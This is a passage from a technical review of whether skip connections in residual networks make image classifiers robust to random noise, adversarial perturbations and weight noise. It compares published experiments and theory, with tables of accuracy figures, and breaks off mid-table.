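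A Lipschitz constant of 0.02 for each branch is probably optimistic. Hauser (2019), in *On Residual Networks Learning a Perturbation from Identity*, trained networks with 6 to 300 residual blocks and measured the length of each block's step F(x) relative to the length of x. On CIFAR-10, the average relative step fell to 0.1 only when the networks' three sections had 34, 38 and 48 blocks, or 120 in total. If F maps zero to zero, its Lipschitz constant L is at least as large as its relative step, because ‖F(x)‖ = ‖F(x) − F(0)‖ ≤ L‖x‖. Hauser's branches contain batch normalisation, which can make F(0) nonzero, so the measured steps are only a rough guide to L. But with 120 blocks and L = 0.1, the limits would allow the network to multiply a perturbation's size by anything from about 0.000003 to 93,000.

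The actual growth may be far below the upper limit. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) points out that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the whole network's constant. A perturbation would reach the limit only if it left every block pointing in exactly the direction that the next block stretches most.

### Growth relative to the signal

Even if we know exactly how much a perturbation grows, we can't tell whether it will change the label, because the distance between classes can change too. Suppose the representations of a cat and a dog are 10 apart and a perturbation moves the cat by 1 toward the dog. A layer that halves every distance leaves them 5 apart and shrinks the perturbation to 0.5, which is still a tenth of the way. If the layer instead doubles the perturbation to 2 and quadruples the distance between the representations to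 40, the perturbation covers only a twentieth of the way.

In *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, Labatie (2018) measures this with a quantity called normalised sensitivity:

normalised sensitivity = (noise ÷ spread of the images at a given layer) / (noise ÷ spread of the images at the input)

A value above 1 means the network amplifies noise relative to the differences between images. In the example, the value is 1 for the first layer and 0.5 for the second.

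Labatie analyses untrained ReLU networks with random weights. In deep plain networks, either the images' representations collapse towards a point or a line, or the normalised sensitivity grows exponentially with depth. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the sensitivity grows much more slowly, as a power of depth. This is a theoretical advantage for residual networks, but it concerns small random noise and untrained weights. The sensitivity is also normalised by the spread of all images. This spread is only a substitute for the distance between classes, which an untrained network has not yet learned to separate.

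### Growth in random networks

Mean-field theory gives more detailed growth rates for random networks. It assumes that every layer is extremely wide, so that each unit sums a very large number of independent random terms. This makes the lengths of representations and the angles between them predictable, even though individual weights are random.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied this theory to plain networks. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with variance σ_w² divided by the layer's width. Within about four layers, the mean squared input to a unit settles at a fixed value q*. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation by an average of

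χ₁ = σ_w² · average of φ′(√q* · z)²

where φ is the activation function and z is a standard normal random number. If χ₁ is below 1, any two inputs converge to the same representation. If it is above 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a fixed level. Poole and colleagues checked the theory on simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer and the activation function tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, and the predictions matched well.

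*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially, with the remaining difference shrinking as e^(−l/ξ) at layer l. For χ₁ below 1, the depth scale is ξ = −1/ln χ₁. With χ₁ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and after 50 layers a small random perturbation has about 7% of its original length. With χ₁ = 1.1, its length grows about 11 times over the same 50 layers, provided it remains small. At χ₁ = 1, it neither grows nor shrinks on average, and ξ becomes infinite.

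Schoenholz and colleagues also trained plain networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked only when the depth was not much greater than ξ. A very deep plain network that trains successfully must therefore start close to χ₁ = 1, where random perturbations change little in length. The exponential rates describe most possible plain networks, but they exaggerate the difference between residual networks and usable plain networks.

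In a random residual block, the branch turns a perturbation u into Ju, which points in a random direction. In a very wide layer, that direction is almost perpendicular to u, so the squared lengths add:

‖u + Ju‖² ≈ ‖u‖² + ‖Ju‖²

If Ju is typically 0.02 times as long as u, each block multiplies the perturbation's length by √(1 + 0.02²), and 50 blocks increase it by only 1%. In the worst case, a branch constant of 0.02 allows an increase of up to 169%. With random weights, the typical perturbation therefore grows much less than the worst one, even before we consider the shape of the data.

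In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) calculated how this growth accumulates with depth. The table compares their results with those for plain networks. The last column covers perturbations small enough for the Jacobian to describe their effect.

| Random network | Squared distance between two different inputs | Cosine of the angle between them | Squared length of a very small random perturbation |
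|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, tanh, χ₁ below 1 | shrinks exponentially | approaches 1 exponentially | shrinks exponentially |
| Plain, tanh, χ₁ above 1 | approaches a fixed value exponentially | approaches a value below 1 exponentially | grows exponentially |
| Residual, tanh | grows in proportion to depth l | approaches a value below 1 as a power of l | grows as e^(A√l), for a constant A |
| Residual, ReLU | grows exponentially | approaches 1, with a gap proportional to 1/l² | grows exponentially |

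Tanh limits the size of each branch's output, so every block adds a similar amount to the representation's squared length. As the representation gets longer, more units reach the flat ends of the tanh curve, where a small change in the input has little effect. A small perturbation therefore grows more slowly in later blocks. In the simplest version, with σ_w = 1, the formula implies that the 100th block increases the perturbation's squared length by about 5% and the 10,000th by about 0.5%.

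ReLU has no upper limit, so it lacks this protection. In the ReLU version that Yang and Schoenholz study, each branch has a second set of random weights with variance parameter σ_v². Every block multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation by 1 + ½σ_v²σ_w². With σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, the factor is 2.27, and in their simulations the numbers became too large for the computer after about 100 layers. The image classifiers of He and colleagues use ReLU, so it would be wrong to say that skip connections generally replace exponential growth with polynomial growth.

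Perturbations grow much more slowly in relative terms. In a deep ReLU residual network, the representation gets longer at the same rate as the perturbation, so their relative size stays about the same. But the angle between the representations of two different images shrinks, and the distance between them, relative to their length, is proportional to 1/l at layer l. A sufficiently small perturbation therefore grows relative to the distance between images roughly in proportion to depth. This agrees with the power-law growth with depth that Labatie found for residual networks with batch normalisation.

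These calculations are for infinitely wide, fully connected networks without convolutions or batch normalisation. They also assume that the weights used to compute gradients are independent of those used in the forward pass, although a real network uses the same weights for both. Yang and Schoenholz warn that the results may not apply to the residual networks used in practice.

The theory covers only untrained networks, but it can predict which ones will train well. Yang and Schoenholz trained many residual networks on MNIST with different depths and starting weights. Among the ReLU networks, the most accurate were those whose starting weights pushed inputs furthest apart without making the numbers overflow. Yang and Schoenholz did not measure robustness, but this result is some evidence against the idea that residual networks succeed because they keep nearby inputs together.

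### Growth in trained residual networks

After training, the weights are no longer random, and the branches may stretch some directions much more than others. The singular values of a Jacobian measure this stretching. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that remain perpendicular at the output, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks them.

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* calculated the singular values for ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 after training on CIFAR-10. In both networks, a ReLU follows the addition in each block, so the block's Jacobian is D(I + J), where D is a diagonal matrix with 1s for active units and 0s for inactive ones. This ReLU can remove a perturbation completely, so the lower limit of (1 − L)ᴺ doesn't apply. The upper limit still applies, because ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.

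Most singular values of the ordinary residual blocks' Jacobians were 1, with some above 1 and some at 0, and they hardly changed from one image to another. The skip connection alone does not guarantee this pattern. When the researchers replaced a block's trained weights with random ones of the same overall size, the singular values spread out and no large group remained at 1. The blocks that reduce the image's resolution at the start of the second and third stages also had few singular values near 1. The product of the Jacobians of all the blocks in a stage had no group of singular values at 1, but it had a few very large ones.

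They then followed FGSM perturbations and uniform random noise of the same length through ResNet-110. In the first two of its three stages, both mostly grew, and the FGSM perturbations grew faster. In the third stage, the random noise shrank while the FGSM perturbations increased sharply near the end. The number of singular values above 1 was falling at that point, so perturbations could grow in fewer directions. But the FGSM perturbations, unlike the random noise, had lined up with the direction that the last block stretches most.

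A block can barely amplify random perturbations on average and still greatly amplify a perturbation in one particular direction. Suppose a block acts on 4,096 numbers and has 4,095 singular values of 1 and one of 10. A random perturbation's squared length is, on average, spread evenly over all directions, so its length typically grows by a factor of √((4,095 + 10²) / 4,096) ≈ 1.012, or about 1.2%. A perturbation in the direction with singular value 10 becomes ten times longer. Knowing that most singular values are 1 is therefore good evidence that random noise will grow little, but almost no evidence about how much an attacker could amplify a perturbation by searching for the exceptions.

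The experiment plots the growth of perturbations for only ten images, uses only one attack, and includes no plain network. A plain network may show the same difference between random and adversarial perturbations.

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, measured the Jacobians of the residual branches in residual networks trained on five image datasets. In each network, the branches largely shared the directions along which they stretched small perturbations most. In fully connected networks, there were no more of these directions than classes. The largest singular value of a branch's Jacobian fell roughly as 1/i with the block's position i.

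This alignment also explains the nearly straight, evenly spaced paths that Gai and Zhang had observed. Each block adds a similar step in the same direction, so the representation moves along a line. But a perturbation in that direction also grows at every block. If the pattern held exactly from the first of 16 blocks, the total growth would be

(1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3) ⋯ (1 + 1/16) = 17

The growth that straight paths allow in theory may therefore occur in trained networks too, in the directions that matter most for the label.

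Random noise would grow much less than an adversarial perturbation. Suppose a network with 512 units per layer and ten classes enlarges ten directions 17 times and leaves the other 502 unchanged. A random perturbation typically becomes about 2.6 times longer. If the differences between classes lie in the ten enlarged directions, they grow 17 times, so the noise shrinks to about 15% of its original size relative to those differences. An adversarial perturbation in the same ten directions keeps its full relative size. Residual connections could therefore plausibly protect a network against random noise but not against an attacker, although a plain network could get the same benefit by shrinking the other 502 directions.

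The 1/i pattern holds on the training images, but Li and Papyan observed that growth becomes exponential at the classification boundary, where an attacker tries to push the image. They also proved that in a simplified model with two classes, an optimal network can have the same largest singular value in every block. If that value is s, a perturbation in the aligned direction grows by a factor of (1 + s)ᴺ over N blocks, which is the worst-case limit. They trained their networks with strong weight decay, which strengthens the alignment, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary networks.

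When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from networks with eight blocks, the alignment disappeared. This is not evidence that plain networks stay further from their worst case and are therefore safer. The arbitrary order of a plain layer's units can hide an alignment, just as it can distort Gai and Zhang's path scores. Growth can also concentrate in a few directions without any particular agreement between individual layers. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) shows that when a product of matrices has a few clearly dominant singular values, multiplying it by further matrices on the input side barely changes its dominant output directions.

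### Blocks that cannot push inputs apart

Since a skip connection permits exponential growth in the worst case, a guarantee has to come from the residual branch. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants*, first treat an ordinary residual network as a continuous flow, with depth in place of time. If a branch has weight matrices A₁ and A₂, they prove that

distance at time t ≤ starting distance · exp(∫ ‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ ds)

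Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and the integral runs from 0 to t. This is the continuous form of the (1 + L)ᴺ limit. If the integral is 1, the distance grows by a factor of at most e (about 2.72), compared with 2.69 for the 50 separate blocks.

Zhang and Schaeffer then change the branch so that the exponential factor disappears. Their ResNet-S uses the same matrix twice, with a minus sign:

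xₙ₊₁ = ReLU(xₙ − Aᵀ · ReLU(Axₙ + b₁) + b₂)

Aᵀ is the transpose of A, which is A with its rows and columns swapped, and b₁ and b₂ are constants that the network learns. For example, if x is a single number and the branch's ReLU is active, the block multiplies a perturbation of x by 1 − a², where a is the weight. This factor lies between −1 and 1 as long as a² is at most 2, so the perturbation can't grow. For matrices, the corresponding condition is ‖A‖ ≤ √2. If every residual block meets it, the limit on the network's sensitivity doesn't depend on the number of blocks.

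The minus sign lets the branch subtract part of a perturbation, which an ordinary branch has to learn to do. The guarantee also means that these blocks can't push images of different classes further apart. Training only penalises large weights, so it doesn't ensure that every matrix meets the condition.

The second variant, ResNet-D, allows only non-negative weights in A₂. This restricts how long the representations can become, but the limit on sensitivity still depends on the size of the weights in every block. Zhang and Schaeffer trained both variants on clean images and tested them on images with Gaussian noise and on images overlaid with a faint copy of another picture. The table shows the shallowest and deepest networks of each kind. The fifth column gives the accuracy under the stronger noise divided by the clean accuracy, and the last gives the result of adding the other picture at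 75% strength.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Noise of size 0.02 | Noise of size 0.05 | Share of accuracy kept at 0.05 | Added picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-D, 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 88.02% | 83.52% | 50.55% | 57% | 41.24% |
| ResNet-D, 72 layers, CIFAR-10 | 91.79% | 86.95% | 61.73% | 67% | 40.25% |
| ResNet-S, 11 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.73% | 82.43% | 52.44% | 60% | 33.66% |
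| ResNet-S, 38 layers, CIFAR-10 | 89.00% | 85.67% | 59.86% | 67% | 34.13% |
| ResNet-D, 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 59.04% | 46.15% | 16.01% | 27% | 29.92% |
| ResNet-D, 54 layers, CIFAR-100 | 66.78% | 52.82% | 23.08% | 35% | 33.17% |
| ResNet-S, 11 layers, CIFAR-100 | 57.81% | 45.65% | 21.57% | 37% | 34.78% |
| ResNet-S, 29 layers, CIFAR-100 | 61.20% | 54.72% | 31.66% | 52% | 35.63% |

The deeper networks in the table kept a larger share of their accuracy under noise, even though ResNet-D's theoretical limit can get worse with depth. Depth helped much less with the added picture. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-D went from 41.24% with 18 layers to 32.07% with 54 and 40.25% with 72.

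ResNet-S has the stronger guarantee, but it did not always do better in tests. On CIFAR-10, the deepest networks of both kinds kept 67% of their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the 29-layer ResNet-S did much better than any ResNet-D, but a 20-layer ResNet-S kept only 35%, slightly less than the 37% of a 36-layer ResNet-D. Zhang and Schaeffer did not run the same tests on an ordinary ResNet or a plain network, and they used no adversarial attack. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the skip connections made any difference.

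## What happens when only the skip connections are removed?

The most direct test of whether skip connections make a network robust is to remove them, train the resulting plain network, and perturb both networks in the same way. Four experiments on perturbed images come close to this design, but their results conflict. They used only random noise or FGSM, a one-step attack, so none measured robust accuracy against a strong attacker. Residual networks did better more consistently in experiments that perturbed the weights instead of the image, but resistance to weight noise is a different property from resistance to image perturbations.

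### Random noise on the image

In Gai and Zhang's test with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, the residual network's accuracy fell more slowly than the plain one's. Both networks had four stages of five blocks. The plain network had also learned, reaching a training loss of 1.773, a little lower than the residual network's 2.075.

Gai and Zhang do not make clear whether the noisy images came from the training set or the test set. In this design, both kinds of network classified nearly all training images correctly. If the noisy images came from the training set, the networks would have started with similar accuracy, and the test would show how well each still classifies images it has already seen once noise is added. On clean test images, the residual network was more accurate by between 7.5 and 34 percentage points, depending on the weight decay. If the noisy images came from the test set, its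 accuracy under noise would reflect this lead, although the lead alone wouldn't make accuracy fall more slowly.

Gai and Zhang also measured how far the noise moved each network's final representation, as a share of that representation's length. The share was smaller in the residual network, but this doesn't show that the noise did less harm. Suppose noise moves a representation of length 10 by 1, or 10%, and the nearest other class is 5 away. If the network adds the same perpendicular vector of length 17.3 to every image's representation, the length rises to about 20 and the share drops to 5%. The noise still moves the representation by 1 and the other class is still 5 away, so the noise is as dangerous as before.

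This problem also affects *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, the small-network study in which the plain network misclassified digits with noise of maximum amplitude 0.1 and the residual network did so only above 0.5. Both networks had 15 layers of 1,064 sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1, and the residual one had a skip connection around every layer. In a version of the residual network with separate weights for each layer, the branches from the fourth layer on gave practically the same output for every image. They lengthened the representation, which lowers the measured ratio of noise to signal, without separating the classes.

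The points at which the networks began to misclassify are better evidence, because they don't depend on this ratio. A branch whose output is the same for every image also adds no noise, so the later layers of that residual network would have mostly passed the signal along. This may be why the network tolerated so much noise. This effect depends on the sigmoid flattening out at both ends, so we can't assume that it happens with ReLU.

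The plain network in this study seems unusually fragile. Szegedy and colleagues found that Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in a plain network with two hidden layers on the same set of digits. Uniform noise with a maximum of 0.1 is weaker, if both studies used the same brightness scale. The failure may therefore come from stacking 15 sigmoid layers, which are hard to train, and a shallower plain network might have done much better. The study reports clean test errors of 1.4% and 1.8% for two versions of the residual network but none for the plain one, so we can't check how well the plain network had learned.

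The study also offers a theoretical reason why its plain network suppressed very small noise better than the residual one. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so the paper concludes that small noise always shrinks as it passes through a plain layer. But the derivation leaves out the weights that multiply the noise before it reaches the sigmoid. With a weight of 8, a unit at its steepest point doubles the noise, because 8 · 1/4 = 2. The measurement still holds for the network tested, but it doesn't establish that plain sigmoid networks generally suppress small noise.

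### One-step attacks

Gai and Zhang's residual network also lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) varied the networks' depth and width as well, which shows how much such a result depends on the pair of networks chosen.

They expected skip connections to help because of a theory that treats each ReLU layer as solving a reconstruction problem. Suppose we want to rebuild the layer's input x from a few stored patterns, which are the columns of a matrix B. The best non-negative amounts w of each pattern minimise

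½ · ‖x − Bw‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of w)

where λ is a penalty that keeps most of the amounts at zero. A ReLU layer computes ReLU(Bᵀx − λ), which is a rough answer to this problem in a single step. The less the patterns overlap, the less sensitive the solution is to noise in x. Mutual coherence measures the worst overlap, as the largest cosine between any two columns, ignoring its sign.

We can also write a whole network as one large problem of this kind, with a single matrix containing the weights of all layers. Skip connections fill in extra blocks of this matrix. The matrix's structure sets a minimum for its mutual coherence, called the Welch bound, and both extra layers and skip connections lower that minimum. But training may not reach the lower coherence this makes possible, so an experiment is still needed.

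Cazenavette and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had three sections made of units with two convolutional layers. In the residual version, a skip connection carried each unit's input past its first layer. The plain version had no skip connections but the same number of learned parameters, and both versions used batch normalisation. Depth is the number of units per section, and width is the number of filters in each layer of the first section. The networks were very narrow, with 4, 8 and 16 filters per layer in the three sections at width 4.

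At width 4, the residual networks were consistently more robust to FGSM than the plain networks, and they became more robust with depth. At width 8, the plain networks were more robust at depths 3 and 4. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that these residual networks reached zero training loss so quickly that their weights stopped changing before the late stage of training, when robustness usually improves most. However, their training curves show this late improvement in networks that compute their answer iteratively, while an ordinary feed-forward network became less robust as training continued. That network had a depth of 1, so deeper networks may behave differently, but the explanation needs to be tested directly.

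The advantage at greater depths is also hard to interpret, because the deep plain networks trained poorly at both widths. Their lower clean accuracy would make them look less robust, but poor training can also distort the gradients that FGSM relies on, which could make them look more robust. The results therefore suggest that the residual versions of these narrow networks are more robust, but the two exceptions at width 8 show that deleting skip connections does not always reduce measured robustness.

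The paper's main proposal is an iterative network called deep pursuit. After an ordinary pass through the layers, the network revises each layer's output several times so that it better reconstructs the previous layer and agrees with the layers that follow. An older method finishes revising one layer's output before moving on to the next and passes any remaining error forward. It also has no obvious way to include skip connections.

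With skip connections, deep pursuit needed very few iterations to become more robust to FGSM than the older method. Without them, it needed more, probably because each iteration then carries information only to neighbouring layers. Skip connections therefore helped here by speeding up an exchange of information that doesn't take place in an ordinary residual network. The result also depends on FGSM being a one-step attack, which may be a poor test of a network that revises its answer ten times.

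On MNIST, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) found in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* that the plain network was more robust than the residual one. They wanted to decide between two explanations of adversarial errors. The first was that a perturbation switches off units that ought to be active, in which case a skip connection should help by carrying the earlier signal around those units. The second was that small errors accumulate from layer to layer until they activate the wrong units. Because the residual network resisted FGSM no better than the plain one, they concluded that accumulation was the main cause.

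They also tried transfer attacks, in which they used FGSM to compute a perturbation on one network and then applied it to another. Some of their networks used a capped ReLU, which limits every output to at most 1. The table gives accuracy for a perturbation limit of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy of the plain network | Accuracy of the residual network |
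|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.88% | 89.49% |
| Plain with capped ReLU | 94.00% | 90.73% |
| Residual | 94.46% | 61.88% |
| Residual with capped ReLU | 94.21% | 78.70% |

The plain network scored 12 points higher when each network faced perturbations computed on itself. FGSM could have found better perturbations on the residual network, but the second row makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. In that row, both networks faced perturbations computed on a plain network with capped ReLU. Transfer attacks usually work better between similar networks, so these perturbations should have hurt the plain network more, but it still scored about three points higher.

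However, the two networks differed in more than the skip connection. Each had three convolutional layers, but the third layer's filters covered 5 by 5 positions in the plain network and a single position in the residual one. That layer therefore had 5 · 5 · 128 · 128 = 409,600 weights in the plain network and 128 · 128 = 16,384 in the residual one. Only the residual network had a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small region. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and the table has no clean accuracies to compare the gap with.

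The conclusion about accumulating errors is even weaker. Errors have little room to accumulate across three convolutional layers, and a skip connection does not remove errors already in the signal. Capping the ReLU should limit accumulation in either network. It raised the plain network's accuracy under its own attack from 73.88% to 87.74%, but lowered the residual network's from 61.88% to 58.51%. If accumulation were the main cause in both, we would expect the cap to help both.

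### A plain network that computes the same function

Even a perfectly matched comparison changes more than the wiring. Yu and Tomasi show this with simplified networks in which every block has one convolutional layer and no batch normalisation. If we treat the convolution as an ordinary matrix, the residual block computes ReLU(x + Rx) and the plain block computes ReLU(Px), where R and P hold the learned weights. Since x + Rx = (I + R)x, both blocks compute the same function whenever

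P = I + R

For example, suppose a residual block has the weights 0.1 and −0.2 in its first row and 0.3 and 0 in its second. A plain block with 1.1 and −0.2 in the first row and 0.3 and 1 in the second gives the same output for every input. In a convolutional layer, the 1s are added to the centre weight of each filter that connects a channel to itself. Yu and Tomasi call these weights the identity entries.

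Simplified plain networks can therefore compute exactly the same functions as simplified residual networks with the same number of weights, but training searches among these functions differently. A plain network usually starts training with small random weights. In Yu and Tomasi's residual networks, the starting weights in R were much smaller still. In an equivalent plain network, the identity entries would start near 1 and all other entries near 0.

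Weight decay also affects the two networks differently. In a plain network, it penalises ‖P‖² and so pulls every weight towards 0. In a residual network, it penalises ‖R‖², which equals ‖P − I‖², so in the translated network it pulls the identity entries towards 1. This difference is why, in the two-dimensional example, the plain layers erased a perturbation while the residual blocks preserved it.

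A plain network remains equivalent to the residual network at every training step if it starts from the translated weights, uses the translated penalty, and is trained on the images in the same order. Yu and Tomasi confirmed this on CIFAR-10. The table gives the errors on clean test images.

| Layers | Plain, usual starting weights | Residual | Plain, translated starting weights and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
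| 20 | 12.63% | 11.31% | 11.21% |
| 32 | 13.49% | 11.43% | 10.85% |
| 44 | 22.13% | 11.82% | 11.59% |

The last two columns would be identical in exact arithmetic. After one training step, rounding errors had made some values differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, and these differences slowly grew when a ReLU set a slightly negative number to zero in one network and let a slightly positive one through in the other. The 44-layer plain network with the usual start was also handicapped by a learning rate ten times smaller than that of the other networks, which Yu and Tomasi had to use because the network learned nothing at the higher rate.

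Training moved the weights much less than the distance between the two starting points. In the 32-layer residual network, translated into a plain one, most identity entries were still around 0.9 after training, whereas the plain network with the usual initialization had only 26 weights larger than 0.7 in absolute value. The two networks evidently ended up in different regions of the same weight space.

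Yu and Tomasi did not test these networks on perturbed images. But equivalent networks compute the same function, so they produce the same output for every image, including adversarial ones. If the simplified residual network were more robust than the usual plain network, a plain network could gain the same robustness without skip connections, through different starting weights and a different penalty.

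Given this equivalence, removing the skip connections changes both where the weights start and the values weight decay pulls them towards. To test which change matters for robustness, an experimenter could make one at a time, either by starting a plain network near the identity but pulling its weights towards 0, or by using the usual start and pulling the identity entries towards 1.

The exact translation doesn't extend to the residual blocks in common use, which have a ReLU inside the branch. Adding 1 to some of the weights can't reproduce a path that bypasses the ReLU. Yu and Tomasi found that the simplified networks had the same training advantages as the standard ones, but to a lesser degree. Starting weights and weight decay may therefore explain only part of what skip connections do in standard networks.

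### Noise in the weights

Yu and Tomasi did test what happens when noise enters the weights. They measured each layer's cushion, a quantity from earlier work on why networks perform well on new data. For a layer with weight matrix A and input x, the cushion is

μ = ‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖x‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A large cushion means that the layer's output is large compared with the size of its weights. Random noise in proportion to those weights then changes the output relatively little. If the layer has n inputs and the noise is 10% as large as A, the output typically changes by a share of 0.1 / (μ√n).

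A layer with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and purely random weights has a cushion of about 1/√100 = 0.1, so 10% noise in the weights changes the output by about 10%. A residual layer of the same size has the matrix I + R, where I is the skip connection. ‖I‖ is √100 = 10, so if R is one tenth as large, ‖R‖ is 1. If we count the 1s from the skip connection among the weights, the cushion is again about 0.1. If we leave them out and divide by ‖R‖, the cushion is about 1, and 10% noise in R changes the output by only about 1%.

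Yu and Tomasi leave the 1s out. This is reasonable for a device that stores the learned weights imprecisely but adds the block's input exactly, because only R receives noise. The result therefore also depends on the kind of noise. If every stored weight received noise of the same absolute size, and both layers kept the signal at the same length, the residual layer in the example would have no advantage.

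In their trained 20- and 32-layer networks, the residual version had larger cushions in all but two layers. The advantage was probably much smaller than the factor of ten in the example, because training greatly enlarges R. In the 32-layer residual network, the absolute values of the learned weights added up to about 800 before training and about 19,000 afterwards. In the plain network, they added up to about 25,000.

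For standard networks with batch normalisation, Yu and Tomasi report a far more dramatic difference. They used the interlayer cushion, which replaces the weights with the Jacobian J of a whole block:

μ = √n · ‖Jx‖ / (‖J‖ · ‖x‖)

In the fifth of nine blocks of a 20-layer network, the average was 0.20 with the skip connection and 0.00000027 without it, a ratio of about 740,000. The second figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that a network that trains successfully contains a block extremely sensitive to noise.

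The formula compares two growth factors. ‖J‖/√n is the factor by which the block typically stretches a small random perturbation. ‖Jx‖/‖x‖ is the factor for a perturbation in the direction of x, which changes every value in the representation by the same percentage. In a network of ReLU layers without normalisation or added constants, doubling the input doubles the output, and Jx equals the block's output. The interlayer cushion then compares the signal with the noise, as intended.

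Batch normalisation can break this connection. Suppose a block normalises two numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. The input (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, so the output is (1, −1). Doubling the input to (6, 2) doubles both the mean and the spread, so the output is still (1, −1). Because scaling x slightly doesn't change the output, Jx = 0 and the interlayer cushion is 0, even though the output is not zero.

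With a skip connection, the same block gives (3, 1) + (1, −1) = (4, 0) for the first input and (6, 2) + (1, −1) = (7, 1) for the second. The output now changes by (3, 1), which is x, so Jx = x. The interlayer cushion is no longer 0, but only because the skip connection carries the scale of the input past the normalisation, which is unrelated to how well the block resists noise.

The measured values fit this explanation. The plain block contains two normalisation layers, and its value of 0.00000027 is close to the relative precision of the arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, about 0.0000001. We would expect such a value if Jx were zero apart from rounding or the small constant that batch normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero. For the residual block, if Jx is about equal to x, a cushion of 0.20 means that the block typically stretches random perturbations about fivefold, which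 does not suggest great stability.

This is an inference, since Yu and Tomasi do not discuss the cause of the tiny value. It also holds only if batch normalisation computed its mean and spread from the images being processed. Networks normally use fixed values after training, and these would not cancel a change of scale. Until someone repeats the measurement with fixed values, the ratio of 740,000 is not good evidence about noise. The layer cushions of the simplified networks don't have this problem, because those networks have no batch normalisation.

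In *On the Mathematical Understanding of ResNet with Feynman Path Integral*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2019) added noise to each convolutional weight in proportion to its size. The accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer network without skip connections, fell much faster than that of ResNet-18. The researchers had predicted this because the skip connection carries most of a residual block's signal and the noise affects only the convolutional branch.

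Suppose the branch's output is one tenth as long as the signal on the skip connection, and noise changes the branch's output by 10%. The block's output then changes by about 1%. If the noise is independent from block to block, the changes add up to about √10 · 1% ≈ 3% over ten blocks. In a plain network, where the whole signal passes through the noisy weights, ten layers with 10% noise would change the output by about √10 · 10% ≈ 32%.

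Yin and colleagues found some support for the assumption that the branches are small. In ResNet-34, the variance of the branches' outputs fell with depth while the variance of the combined signal grew. Their accuracy test is less conclusive, because VGG-16 and ResNet-18 differ in more than their skip connections. The calculation gives good reason to expect skip connections to help under proportional weight noise, but comparing these two networks can't show how much.

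Gai and Zhang also ran a test in which they disturbed the units instead of the weights. In five-block networks trained on MNIST, they took the units in one layer that mattered most for each class and replaced their values with those of the same units one layer earlier. The residual network's accuracy hardly changed, while the plain network's fell rapidly as they replaced the values of more units.

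Replacing a unit's value with its earlier one disrupts a residual network much less than a plain network. In a residual network, the skip connection carries the earlier value forward, so restoring it only removes the contribution of one branch. The units of a plain network are in arbitrary order, so a unit's earlier value has no particular connection with its later one. Gai and Zhang therefore removed a small correction from the residual network but inserted unrelated numbers into the plain one. A fairer test would add noise of the same relative size to the units of both.

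### Why resistance to weight noise is not robustness to attack

Skip connections protect a residual network from noise in the branch weights because that noise doesn't change the signal on the skip connection. This doesn't protect the network against a changed image, because the perturbation travels along the skip connection with the signal. Weight noise is also random, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation to the image.

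Yu and Tomasi's translation turns a simplified residual network into a plain network that computes the same function. For example, a residual block that computes x + 0.1x becomes a plain block that computes 1.1x. If noise increases each stored weight by 10%, the residual block computes x + 0.11x, which is 0.9% too large, and the plain block computes 1.21x, which is 10% too large. But if an attacker changes x instead, both blocks still give the same output. Whole networks can likewise differ greatly in their resistance to proportional weight noise, because that depends on how each network stores its function. They still have exactly the same robust accuracy under every attack, since a network's answer to a perturbed image depends only on the function it computes.

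## Do standard residual networks withstand noise better than VGG networks?

Engineers usually choose between complete architectures rather than between versions of one network with and without skip connections, so many researchers have compared standard architectures after ordinary training on clean images. The network without skip connections is usually VGG, a family of image classifiers from 2014 with 11 to 19 layers. On ImageNet photographs, residual networks withstand random noise better than VGG networks, but on handwritten digits VGG-19 did better under heavy noise. Under attack, which type does better depends on the dataset and on whether the networks use batch normalisation.

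### Altered pixels in handwritten digits

Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, report the clearest result in favour of VGG. They trained five networks on MNIST digits, enlarged from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels. They stopped training each convolutional network when it reached 99% accuracy on validation images. They then made up to 200 random alterations to each test image, each affecting one of the 784 original pixels. In separate tests, they darkened white pixels, whitened black pixels, inverted pixels at the edge of the digit, or inverted pixels anywhere. These alterations are random noise, despite the word "adversarial" in the title, because they don't depend on the network.

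The table gives accuracy after 200 alterations.

| Network | Skip connections | Clean images | White pixels darkened | Black pixels whitened | Edge pixels inverted | Any pixels inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | No | 99.31% | 74.83% | 62.14% | 73.19% | 36.33% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | No | 97.12% | 40.57% | 39.58% | 60.90% | 31.04% |
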